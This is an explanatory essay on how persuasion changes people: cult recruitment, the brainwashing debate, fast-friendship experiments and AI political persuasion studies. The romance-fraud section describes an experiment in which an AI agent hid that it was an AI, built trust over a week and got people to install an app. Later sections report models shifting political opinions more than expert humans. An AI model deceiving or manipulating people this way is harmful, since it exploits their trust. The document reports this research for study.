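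In 2025 Griffiths' group published a trial with 29 members of the clergy from several religions. Those who received psilocybin reported more positive changes in their religious practice and attitudes than those still waiting for it. Sixteen months after their second session, 96% ranked one of the sessions among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives. The participants had already devoted their lives to religion, so the trial shows a strengthening of values they held before and provides little evidence about whether the drug could give those values to someone who lacked them.

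### Expectation, failed blinding and willing volunteers

Control groups work less well in these trials than in most drug research, because someone who hallucinates can tell they have not taken Ritalin. In the first Johns Hopkins trial, the staff in the room misidentified the drug in only about a quarter of sessions, even though the researchers had chosen volunteers with no experience of hallucinogens to make guessing harder. The clergy on the waiting list knew they had received nothing. Participants who know whether they got the real treatment may report the change they hoped for, or disappointment at having missed it.

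The volunteers were also unusual. Flyers for the first trial advertised a study of states of consciousness produced by a substance that some cultures use as a sacrament, and the people who signed up took part regularly in religious or spiritual activities. A committed atheist with no interest in altered states would be unlikely to answer such a flyer, and might react differently to the drug. The volunteers also spent about eight hours talking with a member of staff before the first session.

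Studies of people who take psychedelics outside trials have a further weakness. Beit, Blevins and Evans interviewed 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats. *A Transformative Trip?* concludes that such experiences can be transformative, but people who pay to attend a retreat often hope for exactly that. A 2026 survey, *Learning from boundlessness*, asked participants whether their understanding of themselves and of reality had changed "as part of your transformation", which assumes that a transformation took place.

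Results may also shrink in larger trials, as they did for the social-belonging exercise. In a depression trial reported in 2022, one high dose of psilocybin lowered scores on a 60-point scale by 6.6 points more than a very small dose did after three weeks. In 2025 the company Compass Pathways reported a 3.6-point advantage over a placebo after six weeks, in a trial of 258 people. The trials differed in timing and control group, so an overestimate in the earlier one may explain only part of the gap. No trial of comparable size has tested psilocybin's effect on values.

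### What a conversation has in common with these experiences

One small experiment separated the effect of a religious service from the effect of the drug. On Good Friday in 1962, Walter Pahnke gave psilocybin to ten theology students in Boston and nicotinic acid, which makes the skin flush, to ten others. All of them then listened to the same service and sermon. Most of the psilocybin group reported a mystical experience, but few of the others did. Rick Doblin traced 16 of the 20 about 25 years later. Those who had taken psilocybin still considered the day a high point of their spiritual lives. Most of the control group could barely remember the service, so the sermon had little lasting effect without the drug, even on a willing audience on a holy day.

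A persuasive setting can still have some effect by itself. The four people who had a mystical experience on methylphenidate had the same preparation, music and attentive company as the other participants. In *Tripping on Nothing* (2020), Olson and colleagues gave 33 students a placebo, told them it was a drug like psilocybin, and had actors pretend to feel its effects. About six in ten students reported feeling something. A conversation can also create expectation and trust. But the effects in these studies were mostly brief or mild, and no one has shown that they alter values months later.

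A conversation might matter more before or after such an experience than during it. A convert has to decide what a vision means, and a trusted companion can supply the answer. Ratisbonne saw the Virgin after a friend had given him a medal with her image. All three people Ilivitsky interviewed about their transformations said that support from others had helped and that the change came during a formal activity or ceremony. They also described feeling miserable and exhausted beforehand, which fits James's idea that people change when they have given up struggling.

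Timing may therefore matter more than eloquence for a persuader. Someone who talks to thousands of people will meet a few who are close to a breaking point, and might start one of them on a new way of life, though another person or a quiet evening alone would otherwise have done the same. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to identify people in this state beforehand, randomly assign some of them to the conversation, and measure everyone's values again months later.

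## Who joins a cult after a first meeting, and who stays

Accounts of sudden conversion leave out the people who had the same experience and did not change. Around 1979, two researchers counted such people at workshops run by the Unification Church, which the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded in 1954. Its members, popularly called Moonies, believed that Moon was the Messiah. Young Western converts often gave up their studies or careers, spent long hours raising money in the street, and married partners Moon had picked for them. Many parents could think of no explanation except that their children had been brainwashed.

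### From the first weekend to membership

The sociologist Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential weekend workshop in the London area in 1979. Barker explains in *In God's Name* that guests had no contact with the outside world and few chances to talk to each other without a member present. Members were likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. They also flattered their guests. The Spectator's review of Barker's book about the research (1984) quotes her recollection that someone in Liverpool told her she had a beautiful nose.

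These methods usually failed. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, reports that 90% of the people she followed did not join, and that most of those who joined chose to leave within two years. The Spectator reports that 10% of the group joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 104 guests at a three-week series of workshops in the United States. In *Psychological Induction Into the Large-Group* (1980), he reported that 74 left after the first weekend and nine eventually joined. Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers.

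Galanter needed the church's cooperation, which may have affected his data. In *Research on Destructive Cults*, Langone notes that nearly everyone Galanter approached in the church took part in most of his studies, while another team mailed 100 questionnaires to members of cultic groups and received no replies. Langone suspects that people who answer with their leaders' approval may not answer frankly. This is a good reason to doubt what members said about their mental health, but it matters less for a count of who left after two days.

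Barker also compared joiners with guests who did not join and with similar people who had no connection to the church. BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, lists 224 members and 217 workshop guests among those she surveyed. The converts did not seem especially weak or suggestible. They were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and were often looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. Greil and Rudy (1984) report in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* that Galanter found joiners had a stronger need to belong than other guests. People who considered joining but decided not to had more ties outside the church.

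The first workshop alone lasted a weekend, and most recruits attended more before they joined. Barker's 4% therefore reflects weeks of persuasion followed by up to two years of life among believers. The share that a single conversation would have converted must be much smaller.

### How the starting point changes the rate

Barker's figures form a chain in which each rate applies only to the people who reached the previous stage. If 10% of guests join and 4% are still members after two years, then 40% of joiners stay that long (0.04 / 0.10). For 1,000 guests:

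1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 40 members after two years

The chain could start earlier, with the people whom members stopped in the street. If 2% of them accepted an invitation to visit a centre and 5% of those visitors went on to a workshop (both rates are invented), one in 1,000 of the people stopped would reach a workshop. The share of people who join therefore depends heavily on where the chain starts.

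| Starting group | Number of people | Members two years later | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped in the street (assumed) | 1,000,000 | 40 | 0.004% |
| Accepted an invitation to a centre (assumed) | 20,000 | 40 | 0.2% |
| Came to a workshop | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 40 | 40% |

A worried parent could say that 40% of recruits stay for years, while a defender of the church could describe the same 40 people by saying that its members fail with more than 99.99% of the people they approach. Counting only guests who finished the workshop also raises the rate. If 150 of the 1,000 guests went home early, the 40 members would be 4.7% of the remaining 850, rather than 4% of all the guests. In Galanter's study, the nine joiners were 9% of everyone who came, but 30% of those who stayed beyond the first weekend.

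In a later book, Barker estimated that of every 1,000 people who visited one of the church's centres in 1979, at least 999 were not members by the mid-1980s. This is the better figure for judging a first meeting, because a visit to a centre was often the first real one, while people who gave up a weekend had already shown some interest.

These rates don't measure how many people the church changed. Uninterested people drop out at each stage, so the rate would rise from one stage to the next even if the workshops persuaded nobody. Some converts might have joined another strict religious group if they had never met a Moonie, and Barker met a few who had joined after reading the church's scripture, without attending any workshop. Measuring the workshops' effect would have required inviting people at random.

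Critics of the church reply that 4% is a high rate for such a drastic change of life. They have a point. If a weekend workshop started even half of that 4% on the path to full-time membership, it changed the lives of one guest in 50.

The high turnover also explains why the church looked larger than it was. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, indignant listeners called the station, and one said he knew of hundreds who had joined. He and Barker could both have been right, because so many converts had left. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) adds that the movement had reason to exaggerate its size because it wanted to look successful, and its opponents did too because they wanted to show that it was a threat.

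### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

The best-known explanation of who joins comes from a study of the same church when it had only a handful of American members. John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed the group from early 1962 to mid-1963 and disguised its name. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), they proposed seven conditions that together lead to conversion. They had complete information on 15 of the 21 converts, and all 15 fitted this account.

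Lofland and Stark describe a convert they call Lester, who had left a seminary and lost interest in his graduate studies. He was already searching among unusual religions when he met the group's missionary, Miss Lee, and became strongly attached to her. He turned his life over to her while he still had intellectual doubts about her teaching, and was working through them weeks later. Lofland and Stark repeatedly saw attachment come before belief, and wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

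Ties to outsiders could also draw people away from the group. A newly married student grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and began to accept their beliefs, but his wife could not. He tearfully told the group that he was leaving, though he still thought its message was probably true and took months to stop believing it.

Greil and Rudy compared the model with case studies of ten religious groups, including the Unification Church itself. The second column below shows the number of groups in which they found clear evidence of each condition.

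| Condition | Clear evidence, out of ten groups | Could one encounter supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, lasting tension in the person's life | 7 | No, it comes before the meeting |
| A habit of seeing problems in religious terms | 6 | No, it comes before the meeting |
| An active search for a new religion | 6 | No, it comes before the meeting |
| A turning point, such as moving city or failing a course | 5 | No, but a meeting can come at the right time |
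| A bond with one or more members | 8 | It can begin in one |
| Weak or absent ties to outsiders | 6 | Rarely, since these ties usually weaken over time |
| Daily contact with committed members | 9 | No |

Greil and Rudy conclude that only bonds with members and intensive contact seem indispensable to conversion. Even bonds were missing in two groups, a UFO cult that discouraged its members from forming them and the Mormons. In the Mormon case, though, researchers had shown only that people joined, not that their outlook changed. Weak outside ties mattered mainly in groups that the public disapproved of and that expected recruits to give up their old lives. Friends and relatives could bring people into a respectable group if they already belonged to it.

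Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, had reached a similar conclusion from a study of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members kept their jobs and homes. They examined 504 testimonies in the movement's newspaper. Converts mentioned about three personal problems each from before they joined, and 69% mentioned a spiritual problem such as a lack of purpose. Snow and Phillips had no comparable accounts from people who did not convert, so these figures give only tentative support to the idea that conversion begins with tension. They point out that ordinary Americans also report many problems. In a 1957 survey, 19% said they had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown.

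Converts' memories of earlier unhappiness may also be unreliable, but Galanter tested people while they were still at the workshop. They scored lower on well-being than similar people outside the church, so prior distress probably plays some part.

A single encounter can therefore do little to convert someone in this model. It can start a friendship, and the affection is sometimes immediate. One young housewife felt great love for Lester the first time she saw him, before they had spoken. But after first accepting the beliefs, people usually needed weeks or months of close contact to become fully committed, and sometimes more than a year. Members spent 11 months persuading one woman to move in with them. Within two months of moving in, she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication. Miss Lee won only five fully committed converts in her first two years in America.

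### The brainwashing dispute

The word "brainwashing" entered English in 1950, when the journalist Edward Hunter used it to describe the methods of the Chinese Communists. It became famous after the Korean War, during which some American prisoners signed petitions, made broadcasts for the enemy or confessed to crimes they had not committed. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners, and both later studied civilians whom the Chinese had imprisoned.

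According to Schein, guards in the camps separated leaders from their men, rewarded informers, held back letters with good news and made prisoners attend long political lessons, and did not depend on any mysterious technique. Civilians in Chinese prisons often shared a cell with prisoners who had already confessed and pressed them to do the same. Lofland and Stark quote Schein's conclusion that the strongest influence on such a prisoner was his identification with a "more reformed cellmate". Even under coercion, much of the persuasion seems to have come through personal bonds.

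About 4,400 of the American soldiers went home and 21, or roughly one in 200, chose to stay, though many had been held for more than two years. Most of the 21 eventually left China too. Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners after their release from Chinese prisons and likewise found that few had become convinced Communists.

The psychologist Margaret Singer studied returning prisoners in the 1950s and later interviewed many former cult members. She argued that cults had found methods that were more effective than those used on the prisoners and needed no prison. In her account, recruiters hide what the group is, then gradually take control of how newcomers spend their time and with whom, until they depend on the group for approval and can't check its claims with anyone else. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, her 1986 paper with the sociologist Richard Ofshe, describes programmes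 that combine a new worldview, members who monitor each other, and social or material punishments, which together can make someone "a highly deployable agent" of an organisation. The title refers to their claim that newer programmes attack people's sense of who they are, while older ones mostly attacked their political views.

Some evidence supports parts of this account. Church members told Galanter that deception had brought in about half of the new recruits in the early 1970s. The anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti attended a three-day workshop in California under an assumed identity. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), she reports that she didn't find the brainwashing techniques she had expected, but that subtler social pressure strongly influenced her even though she had come as a researcher.

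Barker's main objection is that the method can't be irresistible if it fails with nine people in ten, or irreversible if most converts later leave. This refutes what many parents had heard from deprogrammers, who charged large sums to kidnap converts and hold them until they gave up their faith, but it doesn't refute Singer's more moderate claims. If one guest in ten catches flu at a workshop, the virus still made that guest ill, even though the other nine resisted it. The low rate of joining shows that the workshop alone was not enough, but not how much it contributed when people did join.

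Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, also criticises the evidence behind the brainwashing theory. Its supporters had rarely studied current members and relied heavily on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Several studies found that deprogrammed members condemned their old groups much more strongly than people who had left on their own. Anthony and Robbins object to equating psychological pressure with physical captivity. A workshop guest who wanted to leave had choices that a prisoner in Korea did not.

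Richardson argues in *A critique of brainwashing claims* that the brainwashing theory survived partly because it suited almost everyone involved. Parents and former members could avoid blame, and religious leaders could present their competitors' success as unfair. A convenient theory can still be correct, so this argument helps explain why the theory was popular but doesn't show that it is false.

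The strong theory has lost most of its academic support. In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association rejected a report by a group Singer had led, saying it lacked scientific rigour, though the board added that it did not have enough information to take a position itself. In 1990 an American federal court refused to let Singer and Ofshe testify about thought reform. But *Geopolitical Mission Strategy*, a study of the church's missionary work, reports that Japanese courts have found the church's methods of winning converts illegal. A court can reach that conclusion without deciding that the methods are irresistible, since deceiving people can be wrong even when most of them see through it.

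Barker and Singer disagree mainly about how much of a convert's decision came from the group and how much from the convert, and counting how many people join can't settle that. They disagree less about the facts than the word "brainwashing" suggests. Barker accepts that groups can influence people strongly, and Singer's argument doesn't require every guest to join.

### Obedience inside the group and values outside it

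People can act like believers without being converted. An American army study classed about 15% of the American prisoners in Korea as collaborators, roughly 30 times the share who refused to go home. So most collaborators still chose to go home when they were free to. The comparison is rough, because some of the 21 who refused feared punishment in America, and some who returned may have changed their political views but gone home because they missed their families.

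Some studies of cults also treat membership as proof of conversion, which Snow and Machalek (1983) criticise in *The Convert as a Social Type*. Greil and Rudy describe active members of the UFO cult who had persistent doubts about its teaching, and Hare Krishna devotees who may have committed themselves long before they understood the movement's teaching. More than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in 1978 at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. Many drank poison in a ritual they had rehearsed. But others were shot trying to escape, and nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, so the number of deaths doesn't measure how many people were convinced.

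A group can also produce extreme behaviour by using values a person already has. Barker spent ten years getting to know a woman she calls Amy, who took part in an attempted hijacking for a religious movement. Amy wanted to make the world a better place and discovered the movement through a yoga class. "The ideology fitted my way of thinking before joining," she told Barker. She took more classes, moved in, lost touch with her family and friends, and eventually went to a remote training centre in South America, where her trainer starved, humiliated and sexually abused her. By then she believed that a just society could require violence. She later left the movement, and Barker describes her as an exemplary citizen.

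Barker saw a milder version of this in the Unification Church. Many converts were ambitious young people from homes that had taught them to work hard and do good. The church persuaded them that selling flowers in the street would help bring about the Kingdom of Heaven. Once they believed this, long hours of selling made sense by the standards they had grown up with. They may have changed their beliefs about how to do good much more than they changed their values.

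People who leave a group may still keep some of its values. Those who left without a deprogrammer often spoke of their old group with some sympathy. Barker later found that a large majority of the first children born into the Unification Church had also left it, even though their parents had been able to teach them its beliefs from birth and so had far more influence over them than any recruiter has over a weekend guest.

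## How fast people become attached, to humans and to chatbots

In Lofland and Stark's study of a small religious group, recruits often grew fond of a member before they believed the group's teachings. If affection generally forms faster than convictions change, a first meeting that persuades nobody could still matter, because someone who likes the persuader will probably agree to talk again and may be slower to question what they hear. A chatbot that people enjoy talking to could have hundreds more conversations this way.

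Feeling close to someone is only part of being attached to them. Friends also spend time together, rely on each other and affect each other's decisions. Experiments can make people feel close in under an hour, but there is much less evidence on whether the other parts of attachment follow.

### Thirty-six questions

The standard method comes from *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness*, by Aron, Melinat and colleagues (1997). Two strangers receive 36 questions on slips of paper, divided into three sets, and spend 15 minutes on each set. One reads a question aloud and both answer. The questions become more personal. An early one is whom they would most like to have as a dinner guest, a later one is about their most terrible memory, and one near the end is when they last cried in front of another person. They also tell each other what they like about one another.

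In the first experiment, 50 pairs of psychology students answered either these personal questions or small-talk questions about things like haircuts and pets. They then rated how close they felt to their partner, partly by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last. The average was 4.06 out of 7 after the personal questions and 3.25 after small talk, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations. If one student were drawn at random from each group, the one who had answered the personal questions would feel closer to their partner about 73% of the time.

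Aron and colleagues also compared the circle ratings with those that 296 similar students gave their closest relationship. After 45 minutes, the average pair of strangers rated themselves closer than about 30% of those students did. The same arithmetic suggests that strangers who chatted about pets and haircuts rated themselves closer than about one student in six did. These results probably reflect people using the scale differently for a pleasant stranger than for a parent or partner, a possibility that Aron and colleagues acknowledge.

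The students were probably not just giving the expected answer. In another of the experiments, the half of the pairs who were not told that the goal was to become close felt as close as the half who were.

Later studies have repeated the basic result, but they suggest that the personal questions matter less than they first seemed to. Sprecher (2021), in *Closeness and other affiliative outcomes generated from the Fast Friends procedure*, gave 103 pairs 24 minutes together, in person or by video. The personal questions produced more closeness than the small-talk questions, and video worked as well as meeting in person. However, pairs who got to know each other in their own way felt almost as close as those who answered the personal questions. Part of the gap in the original experiment may therefore reflect how dull the small-talk questions were.

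Personal questions also bring people closer over text, though less than they do face to face. Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Not such fast friends?*, had 286 pairs talk for 36 minutes, either face to face or by text message. Compared with small talk, personal questions increased closeness by 0.50 SD face to face and by 0.36 SD over text. People who texted felt less close overall, perhaps because typing is slow and they revealed less about themselves in the same time.

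### What remains after a month

Aron and colleagues set out to produce a temporary feeling, and doubted that their procedure created loyalty or commitment. They questioned some of the students again about seven weeks later. Of the 58 pairs they had answers for, 57% had talked again and 35% had done something together. But these students attended the same class and there was no comparison group, so many of them might have talked anyway.

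Slatcher (2010), in *When Harry and Sally met Dick and Jane*, ran a better follow-up. He introduced 60 dating couples to each other in pairs and gave them either the personal questions or small talk. A month later, 10 of the 30 couples in the personal-questions group had been in contact with the couple they met, compared with none of the 30 in the small-talk group. Contact involves both couples, so these 10 are probably five pairs out of a possible 15, which is weaker evidence than 10 out of 30 would be. The personal-questions group was also keener to spend time with the other couple, by 0.97 SD. Slatcher did not ask again how close people felt to the other couple, so the share of closeness that lasted is unknown.

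In Leckfor and colleagues' larger experiment, personal questions made people feel closer but had no clear effect on how much they wanted to meet again. The results for couples may differ because couples are more eager than individual students to make new friends, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Closeness to an AI

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI partners using a 15-minute written version of the procedure. In the study, 492 university students answered each question and then read their partner's answer. The researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand, though the participants thought the exchange was live. Some answers came from six real students and others from Google's PaLM 2 model playing six fictional students.

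When the questions were personal and everyone believed their partner was human, students felt closer to the AI than to the human partners (4.48 versus 3.85 on a nine-point scale, a difference of about 0.36 SD). With small talk, they felt closer to the human partners, but that difference was not statistically significant. The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and students felt closer to partners who revealed more. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back because a stranger might react badly or misuse what they learn, a risk that a language model does not face.

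The human answers may have been a weak comparison. Students felt less close after reading the real students' answers to personal questions than after small talk with them (4.33), the opposite of the procedure's usual result.

The researchers also told some students that their partner was an AI, whether or not this was true. These students felt less close, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and wrote shorter answers, but they still felt closer to their partner at the end than at the beginning. In the comparison that most resembles ordinary use, the published averages imply a score of about 3.7 for an AI that students knew to be an AI, only slightly below the 3.85 for a human they knew to be human.

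Neither kind of partner could react to what a student had just written. A live chatbot or a live human could, so either would probably do better. A current model would probably do better still, since PaLM 2's answers date from February 2024.

| Study | Contact | Comparison | Difference in closeness straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aron and colleagues | 45 minutes, face to face | Personal questions against small talk | 0.88 SD |
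| Slatcher | 45 minutes, two couples | Personal questions against small talk | 1.05 SD |
| Sprecher | 24 minutes, in person or by video | Personal questions against free conversation | No clear difference |
| Leckfor and colleagues | 36 minutes, in person or by text | Personal questions against small talk | 0.50 SD in person, 0.36 SD by text |
| Kleinert and colleagues | 15 minutes, prewritten text | AI against human answers to personal questions, both labelled human | 0.36 SD in favour of the AI |
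| Kleinert and colleagues | 15 minutes, prewritten text | AI label against human label | About 0.25 SD lower with the AI label |

### Three weeks with a companion

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that forming a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use. Most earlier studies that followed people for several weeks had no control group, so Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games.

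The chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. The chatbot group wanted company more than the word-game group did after one and two weeks, but not after three. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly for the better. Both findings are correlations within the chatbot group, so they don't establish cause and effect.

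The experiment is only indirect evidence about attachment, because its main measures concerned humanlike qualities and social life. The researchers paid participants to use the chatbot, so their use of it on 6.6 days a week is weak evidence of attachment, and the other group played word games just as often. The experiment was also probably too small to detect rare severe reactions, such as the delusions some people have developed while using chatbots.

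Other studies recruit people who already use AI companions, and who may warm to a new chatbot faster than most. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), such people talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of these had stopped using chatbots altogether. The true share who stopped may be higher, because people who had lost interest in chatbots had less reason to answer again.

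### How long fraudsters wait

Romance fraud offers some evidence on how long affection takes to produce costly behaviour. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers who had been trafficked. The fraudsters first contact large numbers of people, often by pretending to have texted a wrong number. They then send a promising target frequent personal messages for weeks or months, posing as a friend or romantic partner, and gradually mention their success as investors. Eventually they direct the victim to a fake investment platform. Early investments appear to make money, and the victim can often withdraw some of it before the fraudsters demand large sums.

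In one fraud operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust. The criminals would have little reason to employ so many people for this if they could get the same money from a single conversation. This suggests that repeated contact accounts for much of the fraud's success, although the evidence comes from a business practice and not a controlled test. Some frauds are much quicker. A caller who pretends to be from the victim's bank may get money within an hour, but by creating alarm rather than affection.

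The fraudsters also drop targets who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, so the few who eventually pay are unusual, like the workshop guests who became Moonies. The fraud can work without changing the victims' values, since a lonely person who wants love and a secure retirement still wants both while sending money to an invented partner.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build this kind of trust. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent instructed to hide what it was. Participants trusted the AI more than the human, and one called its company "almost addictive". On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. 46% (about ten people) installed it for the AI, and 18% (about four) for the human.

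The comparison is rough. The AI recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app and were university staff with six hours of training rather than experienced fraudsters. Installing an app is also a much smaller request than handing over one's savings. Nobody made the request on the first day, so the experiment can't show how much the week of contact contributed.

### Whether affection changes values

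None of these studies tested whether people adopted their partner's values, though Aron and colleagues came close. Before their second experiment, students answered 17 questions about their attitudes and habits, such as whether students should dress conventionally. The researchers then paired half of the students with someone who disagreed with them on something important. These pairs felt just as close as the others. The researchers did not ask the 17 questions again after the conversation, so we don't know whether partners had moved towards each other's views.

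That result is encouraging for a persuader who wants opponents to listen, since people can grow fond of someone they disagree with. But if people can feel close without agreeing, affection may put little pressure on them to change their minds. The disagreements may also never have come up, because the questions on the slips did not cover them.

Aron and colleagues did find one change in outlook. After the conversation, students described themselves in ways that implied a more positive view of other people in close relationships. This result had no comparison group, and the researchers thought the change might be temporary.

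*When "In Your Face" Is Not Out of Place* describes an experiment closer to a test of prejudice. Participants answered increasingly personal questions with a woman who was secretly working for the researchers. At some point, she revealed that she was dating another woman. Each participant then fetched a chair and sat near her, and the researchers measured the distance between the chairs. That distance indicates how comfortable someone is with one person a few minutes after a friendly talk. A participant could sit close to her and still hold the same view of gay people in general.

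Kleinert and colleagues tested whether students' values affected how close they felt to a partner, but not whether that closeness changed their values. Students who cared more about the welfare of all people and nature (universalism) felt somewhat closer to partners they believed were human, but not to partners they believed were AIs.

Deep canvassing still provides the best evidence that a personal conversation can change attitudes. Its effect on views about immigrants was less than a tenth of the effect on closeness that Aron and colleagues found, though the two scales measure very different things. Affection for the canvasser may not explain that small change, since a video about a transgender woman worked just as well without the exchange of personal stories.

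## Experiments in which AI argues about politics

Feeling close to a chatbot may not change anyone's opinions, but a chatbot can also argue for a position directly. Researchers have mostly tested such arguments on political questions, with far more participants than the doorstep experiments had.

In the usual design, people taking an online survey rate their agreement with a statement, such as "The government should raise inheritance tax", from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages for about ten minutes with a language model that the researchers have told to argue for the statement, and rate their agreement again. A control group has either a placebo conversation with a model or no conversation.

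Many papers report the effect in "percentage points", meaning distance on the response scale, so an effect of 10 doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. If answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 points, an effect of 10 points is 0.40 SD, five times the 0.08 SD that Kalla and Broockman found for doorstep conversations about immigrants. This comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage, because their effects are usually measured within minutes, while the canvassing researchers waited at least several days. Researchers also pay people to take part in the chatbot experiments, and nobody argues the other side.

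### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, covering 707 political issues in all. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid. Talking to a model moved opinions by about 3 points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

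Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with an extra 1.6 points. The best models of early 2025 moved people by about 10.6 points, so reaching 20 points would take roughly 800,000 times as much computing power if this trend held. Among the commercial models alone, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

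Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, made more difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers also did their own post-training, using more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one that the second model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely available models, but only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

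The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling the model to use stories, appeal to the person's moral outlook or imitate deep canvassing worked less well than telling it to use facts. Moral appeals and deep canvassing also did worse than the instruction only to be persuasive.

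Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points, even when the model was given the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which reports effects of 2.5 to 4 points, found no clear gain from tailoring either. This counts against a common fear that AI will find the argument each person is vulnerable to. If such arguments existed and the models could find them, tailoring should have helped much more.

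Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the best model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points.

### Presidential candidates

People may be harder to move on a choice between candidates they already know well. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this before three national elections. In the United States, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), then had a short conversation with a model that supported one or the other. Afterwards, those who talked to the pro-Trump model were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked to the pro-Harris model. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

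These figures are gaps between two groups that heard opposite arguments, unlike Hackenburg and colleagues' figures. If both models were equally persuasive, each moved the average American by about 1.5 points and the average Canadian or Pole by about 5. The movement came mainly from people who opposed the candidate the model favoured. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris after talking to the model that favoured her, and Harris supporters moved just over 2 points towards Trump after talking to the model that favoured him.

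In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee asked whether a move from 100 to 98 means anything. For most individuals it probably doesn't. But some people did change how they said they would vote, though nobody checked how they actually voted. The share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris model than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump model.

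### AI against campaign advertisements, debaters and canvassers

Until 2025, AI seemed about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no statistically significant difference between AI and human persuasiveness (0.02 SD). Most of the comparisons used models from the GPT-3 or GPT-4 families, often to write a single message. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement.

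Newer models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, conversations with AI raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video. These figures count people who ended up on the other side of the issue, so they can't be compared directly with shifts on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over an extra 19% of participants, GPT-5 16%, Gemini 3 15% and Grok 4 12%. The models ranked in the same order on immigration and the minimum wage.

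An advertisement is a weak benchmark for AI persuasion because it is short and can't answer questions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people experienced in persuasion. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

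The human persuaders had several advantages. Some were the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a persuasion tournament. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy questions that everyone would argue about and had about eight paid hours to research them. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

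| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

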